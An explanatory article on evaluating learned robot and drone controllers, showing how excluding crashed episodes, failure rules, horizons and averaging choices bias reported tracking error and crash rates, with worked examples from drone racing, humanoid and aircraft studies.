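# Evaluating learned controllers that crash: how to report performance and crash rate together

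## What is being measured when a learned controller is tested?

A learned controller is a program, usually a neural network, that has been trained to turn a machine's sensor readings into commands, rather than built from equations an engineer wrote out. Such controllers fly drones, balance humanoid robots and drive cars. *MonoRace* (Bahnam, Ferede and colleagues, 2026) describes one that won a drone race in Abu Dhabi in April 2025. It is a small network, with three layers of 64 artificial neurons, that learned to fly in simulation by reinforcement learning (trial and error guided by a numerical reward). On the drone, which flies at up to 100 km/h, it receives an estimate of position and motion and sends commands directly to the motors 500 times a second.

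Engineers can rarely tell from the numbers inside such a network whether it will fly through a gate or hit it, so they run it many times and record the results. Each run, called an episode, begins from a start state, which is the position, speed and surroundings of the machine when the controller takes over. The episode lasts until the machine crashes or the run reaches its planned length, called the horizon. The horizon may be a number of seconds, two laps of a track, or the length of a movement that a robot has to copy.

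Each episode shows whether the machine crashed and how well it performed. The crash rate is the number of crashed episodes divided by the number started. The performance measure depends on the job. It is lap time for a racing drone, perhaps distance for a walking robot, and total reward for a controller still in training. For a machine that has to follow a path or copy a movement, it is the tracking error, which is the distance between where the machine is and where it was told to be.

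A controller with faster completion times can also crash more often. In Abu Dhabi the team could choose from several networks, named M16 to M23 after their best times in seconds. The more aggressive networks flew faster but were less safe. M23, the slowest, was also the most reliable, with a success rate of 88.4% over 43 flights. Completion times in simulation were close to those on the real track, but simulation predicted real crash rates less well because it left out the errors the drone makes when it estimates its position from camera images.

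A controller that crashes may have no result of the second kind. In the Abu Dhabi race, the clock started when a drone first flew through Gate 1 and stopped when it cleared Gate 11, the last gate, for the second time, so a drone that crashed before then has no completion time. The results table marks a missing time with an "x", and both racers have an "x" in the final, even though the drone won it.

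Tracking error is in one way worse than a measure that becomes undefined after a crash, because it can still be calculated. After a humanoid falls, a computer can keep comparing its position with the intended one, but the result then depends on where the robot landed and how far the intended movement has progressed since. Distance and total reward have sensible values at the moment of a crash, but they mix how well the robot was doing with how long it lasted.

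Testers deal with crashes in different ways. In *SONIC-K1*, Kolesnichenko, Cardenas and Kim (2026) trained a controller that makes a small humanoid robot, the Booster K1, copy recorded human movements. They average its tracking error over successful runs only, a common practice that can make a controller that crashes often look better than it is. In the car-racing experiments of *Efficient Real-World Autonomous Racing via Attenuated Residual Policy Optimization* (2026), the testers respond to a crash by putting the car back on the centreline, adding five seconds to the lap time and letting the episode continue. Every lap then has a time, but the time for a lap with a crash depends partly on the size of the penalty the testers chose.

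### Who decides what a crash is

A crash is sometimes a plain physical fact, but more often the tester has decided what counts as one. *Handling Time Limits*, a documentation page for the widely used reinforcement-learning library Gymnasium, separates episodes that terminate, for example because the robot falls down, from episodes that are truncated by an outside condition, such as a time limit. It counts "a robot going out of bounds" as truncation. That distinction is meant for the learning code, and a tester who used it for scoring would record no crash for a drone that flew out of the arena.

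Other tests define success very strictly. *Rendering-Free Event Frame Simulation for Fast Reinforcement Learning of Autonomous Robot Navigation* (2026) counts an obstacle-course flight as a success only if the drone reaches its goal without touching anything, so brushing a plant is a failure, just as flying into a pole is. The drone succeeded in 5 of 5, 5 of 6 and 4 of 6 flights in three arenas, so few flights that the success percentages are rough.

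The effect of the failure rule is easiest to see when the same controller is scored under several rules. Kolesnichenko and colleagues tested their first release on 1,985 movement clips held out from training. They scored it under three failure rules and in two simulators: Isaac Lab, where they had trained it, and MuJoCo, which has a different physics engine.

| Rule | A run fails if | Success in MuJoCo | Success in Isaac Lab |
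|---|---|---|---|
| No-fall | the base of the body is more than 0.25 m off in height, or its orientation is off by more than 1 radian (about 57°) | 98.4% | 98.7% |
| SONIC rule | the base of the body or the end of any limb is more than 0.25 m off in height | 97.4% | not reported |
| Official | a stricter test, which also limits the error in each foot's position in the world to 0.2 m | 91.9% | 93.1% |

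In MuJoCo, the same network fails on 1.6% of clips (about 32) or 8.1% (about 161), depending on the rule. Changing the simulator while keeping the rule moves these rates by about one percentage point at most. Comparing the 98.7% success rate from Isaac Lab with the 91.9% from MuJoCo would mix the effects of the rule and the simulator. Neither rule is stricter in every case. On a separate set of 200 walking and running clips, the controller scored 99.0% under the SONIC rule and 98.5% under no-fall, so in at least one clip the robot presumably tipped too far while its body and limbs stayed near the right height.

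The right failure rule depends on which outcomes the evaluator wants to avoid. Someone who has to pay for broken robots will care about falls. The official rule counts a foot 0.2 m from its target as a failure, although this is a large tracking error rather than a fall. If the error average covers only successful runs, a stricter rule moves badly tracked clips out of the average and into the failure count, so the same controller looks more accurate and less reliable.

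The horizon also affects the success rate. On LAFAN1, a harder collection of human movements, the controller succeeded in 70.6% of ten-second windows under the SONIC rule, and in 18.5% of the full clips. A longer run leaves more time for something to go wrong, and on very long clips the robot also drifts away from its reference. A crash rate is therefore hard to interpret without its horizon.

The start state matters as well. Patterson, Neumann and colleagues (2023), in *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning*, list randomizing start states among the field's common errors because start states help define the problem, and changing them may make it easier. A study of stunt driving shows that changing them can also make it harder.

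### When two scores disagree about the same runs

*Training-Independent Validation of a Learning-Based Controller for Stunt Maneuvers* (Chandra Shekar, Arab and Yi, 2026) tests a learned controller for the J-turn, in which a car accelerates in reverse, spins through 180 degrees and drives off forwards. The controller was run 1,152 times in the driving simulator CARLA, once for each combination of the chosen weather conditions, start delays and other settings. No trial passed when the manoeuvre began half a second after the simulator placed the car on the road. The car was most likely still settling on its suspension, a start state the controller had never encountered.

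Chandra Shekar and colleagues scored every trial with two tests. The first, built into the test harness (the software that runs the trials and tallies the results), required the car's heading to change by 180 degrees, give or take 25, with no collision flagged. It covered the whole run, including the time after the controller had handed the car back. The second, which they wrote themselves, measured the heading only while the controller was active and allowed 10 degrees either way. It also required the car to be in a state that normal driving could take over, which meant that for the last half second it was neither rotating faster than 20 degrees per second nor sliding at more than 15 degrees to its heading.

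The harness counted 156 successes (13.5%) and the acceptance test counted 195 (16.9%). Although these rates are close, only 80 trials passed both. Of the other 76 that the harness passed, 64 had never completed the turn under the controller, and 12 had completed it but were still spinning or sliding at the end. The harness rejected 115 trials that the acceptance test passed, 42 because the heading kept drifting after the hand-over and 73 solely because of collision flags. Altogether, the two scores differ on 191 trials, or 16.6% of the total.

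The disagreement affects which settings one would choose. The harness rated one combination of settings best, with 54.2% success, but no trial with that combination completes the turn under the acceptance test. The car has typically turned only 158 degrees when the controller stops acting, and it coasts the rest of the way.

The acceptance test is also a choice, and someone else might have allowed 15 degrees. Nor can its 16.9% figure be used as a failure rate on a road. The controller's reported success rate under its training conditions was 90.11%, and most of the drop comes from the grid, which varied the weather, the start, and the controller's own thresholds for switching between phases of the turn. The comparison does show that two reasonable-sounding definitions of success, applied to identical runs, can lead to different recommended settings.

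### Crashes that the controller did not cause

The 73 trials with collision flags are a different sort of problem from a tolerance of 10 or 25 degrees. The scene contained no obstacles or other vehicles. The harness recorded the collisions while the simulator was resetting, and the controller played no part in them. These are faults of the test rig, which includes the simulator, the computers, the network connection and anything else used to test the controller.

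Rig faults can go unnoticed. The CARLA leaderboard is a public test server that runs driving software submitted by research groups and returns an average driving score. For *Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Models*, Jaeger, Chitta and Geiger (2023) submitted the released code and model of LAV, a driving system whose developers had reported a score of 62. It scored 25. After route 53, the software had begun to run out of graphics memory and crash, and the leaderboard, which "fails silently", gave zero to every route on which that happened. Jaeger and colleagues contacted the organisers because some secondary figures looked odd. Their paper shows the result crossed out and explains why.

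They attribute the low score to the memory errors. A rough check suggests that the errors explain much of the gap, but perhaps not all of it. The leaderboard makes 100 runs, and if every run after the 53rd scored zero, the first 53 averaged about 47.

It is not obvious that this was a rig fault, because the errors came from LAV's own released software, not from the server. The zeros are noise if the test is meant to measure how well the learned policy steers. But if it is meant to show whether the released package can drive a car, zero seems fair, since a program that crashes halfway along the route has failed. Reporting only the 25 was misleading either way, because anyone who saw it would have mistaken a software crash for bad driving.

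Faults in simulated physics are harder still to sort out. Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy*, audited benchmarks in which robot arms handle objects. In one episode the robot sets a can in a basket and lets go. The physics engine wrongly computes that the can and the basket wall overlap, pushes them apart in a single step, and the can shoots off at 22 metres per second with no part of the robot touching it. The benchmark records a failure. (A lost can is not a crash, but the bookkeeping is the same.)

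Dropping the affected episodes changes the winner. On five tasks with containers, the benchmark scored the controller HyVLA ahead of another, LingBot-VA, by 90.0% to 83.1%. Without the affected episodes, LingBot-VA leads by 98.0% to 95.6%. Zhou and colleagues point out that dropping these episodes assumes they were as hard as the rest. There is reason to doubt this, because a controller has to get the can to the basket before the basket can throw it out. The fault also affected 19 of LingBot-VA's successes, and 10 of those failed when replayed with the violent push damped. Counting all affected episodes as failures and then as successes puts LingBot-VA's success rate between 75.8% and 98.5% and HyVLA's between 86.0% and 96.0%, so either could be better. Repairing the physics engine and running new episodes worked better. LingBot-VA succeeded in 98 of 100 and HyVLA in 94, a gap within sampling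 noise.

### When a run may come out of the count

A tester may properly remove a run if the fault is independent of the controller and the tester counts and discloses the removals. Independence is easiest to defend when the fault occurs before the controller has done anything. *HexaShell* (2026), a study of AI agents that operate robots by writing code, reports restarting 58 episodes in one of its runs, 49 because the simulator hung at startup and 9 because the episode never began. It lists the causes and states that no episode was abandoned.

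Restarting a trial that was interrupted by a fault is better than deleting it, because every controller is then tested from the same set of start states. *LIBERO-MAX* (2026), a benchmark for robot arms, repairs scene and rendering faults before the final scoring and then scores every case, so all fourteen evaluations cover the same 8,000 cases. *Grounded Recursive Self-Improvement of Robot Agents* (Yang and Xu, 2026) always reruns an episode ended by an infrastructure fault and never counts the interrupted attempt as a failure.

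Such a rule is only as good as its definition of a fault, and people look for faults to excuse failed runs but seldom check the successful ones. Patterson and colleagues warn against removing a training run that has gone wrong, or repeating it with a different random seed, before asking why it went wrong. The same caution applies to test flights. Bahnam and colleagues describe most of the drone network M23's mishaps as "development or hardware-related", but its 88.4% rate still includes all 43 flights. A part may break by chance or because of how the network drove the motors. Testers who cannot tell which do better to count the flight and report what happened.

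## How can leaving out crashed episodes make a crash-prone controller look good?

Testers usually have a sensible reason for leaving crashed episodes out of a performance average. *FALCON-S* (El Hariry, Lima and colleagues, 2026) presents a simulator for small aeroplanes that fly close to the ground and compares five controllers in it. An episode ends early if the aircraft hits the ground or stalls. The paper calls tracking error "not meaningful" once an aircraft has left its flight envelope, the range of conditions in which it can fly under control. It therefore averages errors only over the runs that stayed inside the envelope, and leaves the table cell empty where no run did.

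Including the error after a crash can make the average misleading. Suppose a controller flies 99 times with an altitude error of 0.2 m, then stalls on the hundredth flight and ends up 50 m below the commanded altitude. The average error is about 0.7 m, although no flight had that error. An engineer who wants to know how steadily the controller holds altitude would learn more from the 99 good flights.

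Other studies follow a similar rule. *How Tuning, Reference Preview, Actuator Modeling, and Fallback Policies Change Quadrotor Controller* (2026) tests controllers for four-rotor drones in simulation. An episode ends when the drone is more than 10 m from its intended position or tilts by more than 1.2 radians (about 69°). The study ranks controllers by their error on complete episodes only and reports the error from unfinished episodes separately, as a diagnostic. *RoboAware* (2026), which tests robots on simulated handling tasks, marks an average over successful trials as undefined if no trial succeeded.

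A survivor-only average, meaning performance averaged over the episodes that did not crash, also has a legitimate use, which is to describe how a controller does the job when it completes it. *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science* (2024), a guide to good practice, gives an example in which two controllers pick up an energy bar and succeed in 13 and 14 of 20 attempts. Those counts are too close to show that one controller is more reliable than the other. But among the successful attempts, one controller tends to grasp the bar lower, which might matter to a person working beside the robot.

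All four groups also report how many episodes succeeded, so readers can see the failures. But choosing the controller with the lower average error can still be misleading when the averages leave out crashed episodes, because the two averages may cover very different flights.

### How the harder flights drop out

In an invented example, two learned controllers, A and B, each fly a drone from the same 100 starts, 60 in calm air and 40 in gusts. A never crashes, while B crashes on 36 of the gusty starts.

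| | Controller A | Controller B |
|---|---|---|
| Tracking error in calm air | 0.10 m | 0.12 m |
| Tracking error in gusts (survivors) | 0.30 m | 0.35 m |
| Crashes in calm air | 0 of 60 | 0 of 60 |
| Crashes in gusts | 0 of 40 | 36 of 40 |
| Crash rate | 0% | 36% |
| Survivor-only average | 0.18 m | 0.134 m |

A's average error covers all 100 flights and is (60 × 0.10 + 40 × 0.30) / 100 = 0.18 m. B's covers only the 64 flights that didn't crash, 60 of them in calm air, and is (60 × 0.12 + 4 × 0.35) / 64 = 0.134 m. B's average is about a quarter lower than A's, even though B tracks worse in both calm air and gusts and crashes in more than a third of its flights.

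The general rule is short. Sort the starts into conditions, numbered k. Let w be each condition's share of the starts, s the fraction of its episodes that the controller survives, and m the average error of those survivors. Then

survivor-only average = Σ wₖsₖmₖ / Σ wₖsₖ

Leaving out crashed episodes weights each condition by w × s instead of the intended w. The tester chose 60% calm and 40% gusty starts. B's crashes changed its mix to 94% calm and 6% gusty, while A's average still uses the original mix. This kind of reversal, in which one side loses within every group but wins overall, is called Simpson's paradox.

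Under this rule, crashing more often can also improve a controller's average. If B had crashed on the last four gusty starts as well, its average would have fallen to 0.12 m, its best result so far.

Leaving out crashed episodes creates survivorship bias, which means drawing conclusions from the cases that survived a selection while overlooking those that did not. In the standard example, from the Second World War, analysts in the United States examined the damage on bombers that had returned from their missions. The statistician Abraham Wald saw that the holes marked places where a bomber could be hit and still get home. He proposed adding armour where the returning aircraft were undamaged, since planes hit there had probably not come back. The records of today's mutual funds have the same bias, because many of the worst funds have closed.

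Some robotics researchers already guard against the bias from leaving out failures. *Evaluation-Recording Contamination in Learned Nano-Quadrotor Dynamics* (2026) studies learned models that predict how a very small drone will move. The equivalent of a crash is a prediction that drifts more than 2 m from the truth. The paper warns that an error computed on the surviving predictions "can improve when the most difficult trials vanish", and its main measure includes every start.

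### How large the bias is, and when it reverses

Survey researchers have the same problem with people who do not answer. Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, gives an exact expression for the gap between the average of the recorded values and the average of the whole population. For a controller test it reads

survivor-only average − average over all episodes = Cov(error, survival) / P(survival)

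Survival is 1 for an episode without a crash and 0 otherwise, and P(survival) is the fraction of episodes that survived. Cov is the covariance, which is negative when episodes with large errors are more likely to crash. Meng stresses that the identity needs no statistical assumptions, because the right-hand side only rearranges the left.

The gap also equals the crash rate multiplied by the difference between the survivors' average error and the crashed episodes' average error, which is easier to calculate by hand. Suppose that B's 36 crashed flights would each have had an error of 0.35 m, like its four gusty survivors. B's average over all 100 starts would then be 0.212 m, and the gap would be 0.36 × (0.134 − 0.35), or about −0.078 m. Leaving out the crashed flights would therefore move B from clearly behind A to clearly ahead of it.

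The 0.35 m is the weak point in this calculation. A person who ignores a questionnaire still has an income, which someone with access to the records can look up, but a drone that hit the ground after four seconds has no meaningful tracking error for the rest of its planned flight. It has errors for the first four seconds, but an average that includes them depends on when the drone crashed. The covariance formula is therefore exact only when the tester can define an error for every episode, including the crashed ones. Otherwise, it is still a good guide to the direction of the bias. The formula with w, s and m doesn't require errors for the crashed flights, only a count of them.

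The bias is zero if the crashed episodes would have had the same average error as the survivors. Apart from luck, this can happen if every start has the same chance of a crash, since the survivors are then in effect a random sample. It can also happen if the error would be the same whatever the start. So a high crash rate does not by itself make the survivors' average wrong. Similarly, the National Research Council's *Nonresponse in Social Science Surveys* (2013) explains that bias in surveys depends both on how many people are missing and on how much they differ from those who answered. It cites a compilation of 59 studies that found very little correlation between the nonresponse rate and the bias.

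Flygare and Hedlin, in *Empirical Study on the Size of Nonresponse Bias*, measured the bias directly by asking people questions to which they already had the answers. They mailed a questionnaire to 500 residents of Solna, a town next to Stockholm, and obtained their incomes from the tax agency. About 41% replied, and those who did earned 383,000 kronor on average, compared with 352,000 for the whole sample. A second survey, of a university psychology department, had a lower response rate (28%) but a smaller bias, because those who replied and those who did not had almost identical salaries.

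Crashes are more likely to be related to a controller's performance than unreturned questionnaires are to salary. Gusts that push a drone off its path are also quite likely to make it crash, so large errors and crashes will often occur together. Leaving out the crashed episodes then makes the controller look better than it is, because the average over the remaining episodes is too low for tracking error and too high for distance or reward, where higher is better.

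Leaving out crashes can also make a controller look worse. Suppose B's 36 crashes all came on calm starts, perhaps because those flights went down a narrow corridor where an error of 0.12 m is enough to touch a wall, while the gusty flights took place over an open field. The remaining flights would be 24 calm and 40 gusty, with an average error of 0.264 m, compared with the 0.212 m B would have averaged over all its starts. To know the direction of the bias, a tester therefore has to find out which starts the controller crashed on.

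Even when leaving out failures favours a crash-prone controller, it can still look worse than a more reliable one. An early network of Kolesnichenko and colleagues, trained on only 10 clips of human movement, passed their official test on 63.6% of the held-out clips. Its average error on successful clips was 33.5 mm, more than twice the 15.4 mm of their later network, which fails far less often. The two averages may use different definitions of success. Leaving out the failed clips, about a third of the total, may have made the difference look smaller, but the early network still looked much worse.

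### Free crashes and easy survivors

B's figure of 0.134 m has two separate faults, and correcting one leaves the other in place.

One fault of leaving out crashed episodes is that it adds no penalty for crashing. If B had crashed on half of its calm starts and half of its gusty ones, its 50 survivors, 30 calm and 20 gusty, would have the same mix as the full test, and their average error would be 0.212 m. That average would estimate how closely B tracks without selection bias, but a controller that had the same errors and never crashed would get the same figure. Someone who saw only the average could not tell that B had crashed 50 times.

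The other fault is that B's survivors had easier starts than A's. A tester can partly correct this by weighting each condition by its share of all starts, which gives B an error of 0.6 × 0.12 + 0.4 × 0.35 = 0.212 m and correctly ranks it behind A. Comparing A and B only on starts that both survive also removes this advantage. Reweighting works only if the tester knows which conditions matter and recorded them, and if at least one flight survived in each. Here, four surviving flights represent all 40 gusty starts. Those four may well have met the mildest gusts, in which case 0.35 m is also too low because, like 0.134 m, it leaves out the harder flights.

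The corrected figure also doesn't show the 36 crashes. B's reweighted average is only 0.032 m worse than A's, which might seem acceptable if B were cheaper or faster, but not to anyone who had also seen the crash rate.

### Five controllers and two aircraft

The altitude test of El Hariry and colleagues is a published example of this. Each episode starts 12 to 18 m from a commanded altitude between 20 and 100 m, and the aircraft has to reach that altitude and hold it to within 1 m. The test uses two simulated aircraft: the Airship V7, a prototype designed to fly just above the ground, and the Volantex Ranger, a common remote-controlled plane.

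Three of the controllers are networks trained by reinforcement learning and named after their training methods, PPO, SAC and TD3. The other two are classical. LQR (linear quadratic regulator) multiplies the current errors by fixed gains calculated from a simplified, linear model of the aircraft. MPPI (model predictive path integral control) simulates many random command sequences before each step and blends them, giving more weight to the better ones. The learned methods flew 200 episodes on each aircraft and the classical ones 50. The results for the learned methods are averages over three networks that El Hariry and colleagues trained with different random seeds.

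| Aircraft | Controller | Survived | Reached and held altitude | Error after settling (survivors) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airship V7 | PPO | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.3 m |
| Airship V7 | SAC | 0.8 | 0.5 | 3.5 m |
| Airship V7 | TD3 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 m |
| Airship V7 | LQR | 1.0 | 1.0 | under 0.1 m |
| Airship V7 | MPPI | 0.9 | 0.0 | 30.7 m |
| Volantex Ranger | PPO | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 m |
| Volantex Ranger | SAC | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.0 m |
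| Volantex Ranger | TD3 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.0 m |
| Volantex Ranger | LQR | 0.5 | 0.5 | under 0.1 m |
| Volantex Ranger | MPPI | 0.2 | 0.0 | 28.1 m |

On the Airship, PPO completed every episode, while TD3 lost about a tenth of them. But TD3's error is a third as large as PPO's, so someone who read only the last column would prefer TD3. On the Ranger, LQR is the most precise controller, with an error of about a seventh of a millimetre, but it loses half its flights. El Hariry and colleagues avoid this mistake by putting survival first and treating accuracy separately. They point out that PPO is the only method that survived and reached its altitude in every episode on both aircraft.

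The table does not show whether TD3 and LQR have low errors because they lost the hard flights. It gives one average for each controller and aircraft, with no breakdown by altitude or starting distance, so readers cannot check whether the lost episodes had harder starts. Including the lost episodes would bring TD3's average error level with PPO's if those episodes averaged an error of around 2 m, which is outside the 1 m band. An aircraft heading for a stall may well have been that far off, or further. TD3 may also be the more precise controller on the flights it completes.

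TD3's crashes on the Airship may depend more on training than on the starting conditions. Its survival rate averages 0.9 across three networks, with a standard deviation of 0.2. Because no network can survive more than all of its episodes, a spread that wide means the crashes were unevenly distributed, perhaps mostly on one network. LQR's crashes on the Ranger may instead depend on the starting conditions. If about half the episodes start above the commanded altitude and half below it, a survival rate of 0.5 could mean that LQR fails on every descent, on every climb, or on a scattered half of each, and the difference matters to anyone deciding whether to fly the aircraft.

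In a second test, where the aircraft follow bank and turn commands, the exclusions matter more because there are fewer runs. One of the three PPO networks left the flight envelope during a weaving turn on the Airship, so PPO's average error for that manoeuvre covers only the other two. The SAC and TD3 networks stayed inside the envelope throughout but followed the commands much less closely. El Hariry and colleagues mention the lost run in the text, but their table of bank errors has no survival column to show it.

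Leaving a cell empty protects readers from a misleading number only in extreme cases. In the strongest turbulence, the PPO network flying the Ranger left the envelope on all four manoeuvres, so the table shows a survival rate of 0.00 and a dash. If it had survived one, the table would have shown a number that looked much like any other. El Hariry and colleagues do use judgement elsewhere, giving no settling time for MPPI on the Airship because only about 1% of its episodes reached the commanded altitude, too few for a time to mean much.

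### Surviving without doing the job

MPPI also shows why controllers should not be ranked by survival alone. On the Airship, it survives 93% of its episodes, more than SAC, but reaches and holds the commanded altitude in only 1%. Its settled error is 30.7 m, though the task never requires a change of more than 18 m.

MPPI overshoots because it scores candidate plans over only one second, counting errors in position and airspeed but not vertical speed. A fast climb towards the target therefore scores well until the aircraft has passed it. The aircraft overshoots by 41.5 m on average and fails the task even though it stays in the air. SAC has a milder version of the same problem on the Airship, where about a third of its episodes survive without settling at the commanded altitude.

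Survivor-only error at least reflects this kind of failure, because the average includes an aircraft that is 30 m off and still flying. However, it leaves out aircraft that crashed. The survival rate accounts for those crashes but doesn't measure how far off the surviving aircraft are.

### When recovering costs a controller its good average

Lap times have the same weakness as tracking error, because only finished laps have a time. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning for Quadrotor Racing with Random Obstacles*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a drone to race through gates with obstacles scattered between them, guided by a depth camera. For comparison, they trained a second controller the same way but without the camera images, so it could not see the obstacles. Each controller attempted each of three simulated tracks ten times.

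The controller with the camera finished every lap, while the one without it finished 30%, 20% and 30% of laps on the three tracks. Their lap times were close, at 3.4, 3.6 and 2.9 seconds with the camera and 3.5, 3.8 and 3.1 seconds without. Sun and colleagues call the times comparable and attribute the low success rate to the missing images. But the times without the camera come from only two or three finished laps per track. A drone that cannot see obstacles presumably finishes a lap only when none is in its way, and such laps would be fast with either controller. The drone with the camera also had to fly the laps that needed swerving and was still slightly faster, so the small difference in lap time probably understates its advantage.

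Even when the starts are equally hard, leaving out crashes can select episodes by what happens during them. *PRM-as-a-Judge* (Ji, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compares learned controllers for robot arms in simulation, with 50 attempts per controller on each task. A separate model estimates from video how much of the task is done at each moment of an attempt. The efficiency score calculated from these estimates is close to 100 if progress is steady and complete, and lower if the arm repeatedly loses and regains progress. Averaging this score over only the successful attempts has the same effect here as leaving out crashes.

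On a microphone-handover task, the controller DP (Diffusion Policy) scores highest for efficiency when only successful attempts are counted, with 94.9 against 88.4 for π0 and 84.5 for RDT. But DP completes the task in only 44% of attempts, while π0 completes it in 98% and RDT in all of them. In this test, the testers can also score failed attempts, because those are on video too. Over all 50 attempts, DP's score falls to 66.0 while π0's barely changes, at 88.1, which puts π0 ahead of DP.

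Ji and colleagues suggest that DP has a "narrow success regime". DP finishes an attempt neatly when it stays on track, but it seems to recover poorly once something goes wrong, and the attempt usually fails. Their measure of backtracking, where lower is better, fits this account, averaging 0.26 in DP's successful attempts and 0.96 in π0's. DP's average may be low because the attempts in which it backtracked mostly failed and so were excluded. DP may also have succeeded mainly on the easier arrangements of the scene, where π0 would have backtracked just as little. The averages alone cannot separate these explanations, and both may be true.

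If Ji and colleagues are right about recovery, sorting the starts by difficulty will not remove all the bias. Suppose two drones take off from the same spot and the same gust tips both over. One controller catches its drone half a metre off course and flies on, so the large error counts towards its average. The other controller's drone crashes, so that flight is left out of its average. The controller that saved the flight then has the worse average error, even though it is the better controller.

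## How does the time of the crash change the figures?

One way to address the bias of survivor-only averages is to keep the crashed flights and score each one for as long as it lasted. The resulting up-to-crash average is performance averaged over every step until the crash or the horizon, where a step is one cycle of the control loop, often a fiftieth of a second. This average includes every start, so controller B's gusty flights would count even when they ended in a crash. But the flights cover different lengths of time, so the result depends on when each crash happened.

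### An early crash skips the hard part

Suppose two more drones, flown by controllers C and D, are meant to follow a 10-second path but drift steadily away from it. C's error in second t is 0.02t metres, so it grows from 0.02 m to 0.20 m and averages 0.11 m. D's error is 0.03t metres, and D crashes after second 4. Its four errors, from 0.03 m to 0.12 m, average 0.075 m.

D's error is one and a half times C's in every second that both fly, and D also crashes, yet D's average error is about a third lower. D's average covers only the four seconds before its crash, and C averaged only 0.05 m over those seconds. If D had stayed in the air, it would have averaged 0.165 m. A crash at any point in the first six seconds would give D a lower average than C, and the earlier the crash, the larger the difference.

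The same thing happens in any task that gets harder as it goes on or in which errors build up. In *HIGenNTO*, Jayanti, Yamazaki and colleagues (2026) train humanoid robots to climb stairs, sit on chairs and carry boxes. They point out that a controller whose attempts end early is "scored almost entirely on the easy opening" of each movement. They therefore let the simulation continue after a failure, as the next section explains.

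Errors can build up a great deal in a long run. *DynaMimic* (Xing, Huang and colleagues, 2026) trains a humanoid to copy recorded movements from the LAFAN1 collection. Across 60 full recordings of 102 to 306 seconds, the robot's body parts are on average 1,045 mm from their intended positions. When the same recordings are cut into segments of up to 10 seconds, each with a fresh start, the average is 241 mm. Most of the error in the long runs is therefore drift, which a robot that falls early does not accumulate.

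Xing and colleagues compare their method with an earlier one, SuperMimic. In one 10-second segment, the robot has to get up from the floor. Their controller completes the segment, while SuperMimic's stays on the floor and its run ends after 2.22 seconds, so its error covers only those 2.22 seconds. For slow movements in which more than the feet touch the ground, SuperMimic has the lower average error, 177.5 mm against 183.3 mm, although it earns less reward. Shortened runs may explain this, but Xing and colleagues report no completion rates alongside these errors, so SuperMimic may simply follow such movements more closely.

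Errors are easier to judge when a benchmark also reports completion rates. *HumanTracker* (Liu, Qi and colleagues, 2026) tests several humanoid controllers on the same movements and averages the joint-angle error over the executed part of each run. On jumps, kicks and fast dances, TWIST2 has a lower error (0.112 radians) than SONIC (0.118), the large controller on which SONIC-K1 is based, but TWIST2 completes 39.9% of these clips and SONIC completes 82.1%. A controller can also do well on both measures. In the same test, Humanoid-GPT has the lowest error (0.047) and the highest completion rate (86.9%).

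In *Holosoma-Tracker*, Cao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) always report errors beside success or progress, because a controller that falls early often skips the hardest frames. On 2,500 clips from HumanTracker, one of their controllers, Holosoma-SM, has a joint error of 0.058 radians and completes 84.9% of the clips, while another, Holosoma-Local, has a larger error of 0.075 radians but completes 90.3%. Some of Holosoma-SM's precision is probably real, since it also has the lower error on two sets of walking and handling movements where both controllers complete every clip. Cao and colleagues conclude that low joint error before a failure does not predict completion.

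### The worst errors often come just before the crash

In the drone example, the crash kept large errors out of D's average. A crash can also add large errors if the machine is unstable, meaning that once the controller starts to lose control, the error grows quickly until the machine fails. The average then includes that growth. A standing humanoid is unstable in this sense, and so is the plasma in a tokamak (a ring-shaped fusion device), which the next section discusses.

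Averaging the error only up to the crash can penalise a controller for keeping the robot up longer. Suppose two controllers each balance a humanoid that is pushed after four seconds, and both are 0.05 m off until then. The weaker one is 0.40 m off in the fifth second, and the robot falls. Its average error is (4 × 0.05 + 0.40) / 5 = 0.12 m. The better one is 0.30 m off for four seconds after the push before the robot falls, so its average is (4 × 0.05 + 4 × 0.30) / 8 = 0.175 m. The better controller has the higher average, despite its smaller error after the push, because its average includes four seconds of that larger post-push error instead of one.

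Even when slowing a fall does not raise the average, it may earn no credit. Suppose the error grows exponentially from e₀ until it reaches a limit E, where the machine falls. Then

average error during the fall = (E − e₀) / ln(E / e₀)

The average error doesn't depend on how fast the robot falls. A robot that starts 0.05 m off and falls when it is 0.40 m off has an average error of about 0.17 m, whether it takes half a second or half a minute to fall.

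Real averages can mix both effects. Cao and colleagues ran nine published controllers on 60 clips of getting up and moving on the floor, averaging the error over the frames before failure. Humanoid-GPT completed none of the clips and had the largest error, 144.5 mm. HoloMotion completed 10%, but its error of 109.2 mm was lower than the 139.9 mm of TeleopIT, which completed 70%. HoloMotion's runs may have mostly ended before the hard part, and Humanoid-GPT's error may come mostly from the falls themselves, but we can't tell from the averages alone.

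Including failed trials can also raise or lower the mean completion time. In another test by Cao and colleagues, people steer a robot through a task, and the mean time includes failed trials, which end at the failure. When operators used one version of SONIC to sort objects with both hands, the mean was 48.1 seconds over all trials and 54.6 over the successful ones. The failed trials averaged about 27 seconds, so including them made the controller look faster. When the robot had to kneel and pick up a can, only 10.5% of trials succeeded. The mean was 35.8 seconds over all trials and 28.9 over the successful ones, so including the failures made the same controller look slower.

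### Averaging over steps or over episodes

The tester also has to decide how much a short episode counts. Suppose one episode lasts 100 steps with a mean error of 1, and another crashes after 10 steps with a mean error of 5. Pooling the steps gives (100 × 1 + 10 × 5) / 110 = 1.36, because the crashed episode contributes only about 9% of the steps. Averaging each episode first gives (1 + 5) / 2 = 3, because the crashed episode then counts as much as the full one.

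Pooling the steps estimates how far off the machine is at a random moment of operation, while averaging by episode estimates how far off it is in a typical run. Both are reasonable measures, but pooling gives less weight to episodes that crash earlier, so an episode that crashes almost immediately barely affects the controller's average.

Weighting by episode doesn't always give the higher error, however. Suppose D crashes after second 4 in half of its flights and completes the other half, with an error of 0.03t metres throughout. The short flights average 0.075 m and the full ones 0.165 m. Weighting by episode gives 0.12 m, while pooling the steps gives 0.139 m, because the low-error flights are now the short ones. In general,

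step-weighted average − episode-weighted average = Cov(length, error) / average length

where the error is each episode's own average. This has the same form as Meng's identity in the previous section, with the length of an episode in place of its survival. Pooling gives the lower figure if short episodes tend to have large errors, and the higher figure if they tend to have small ones.

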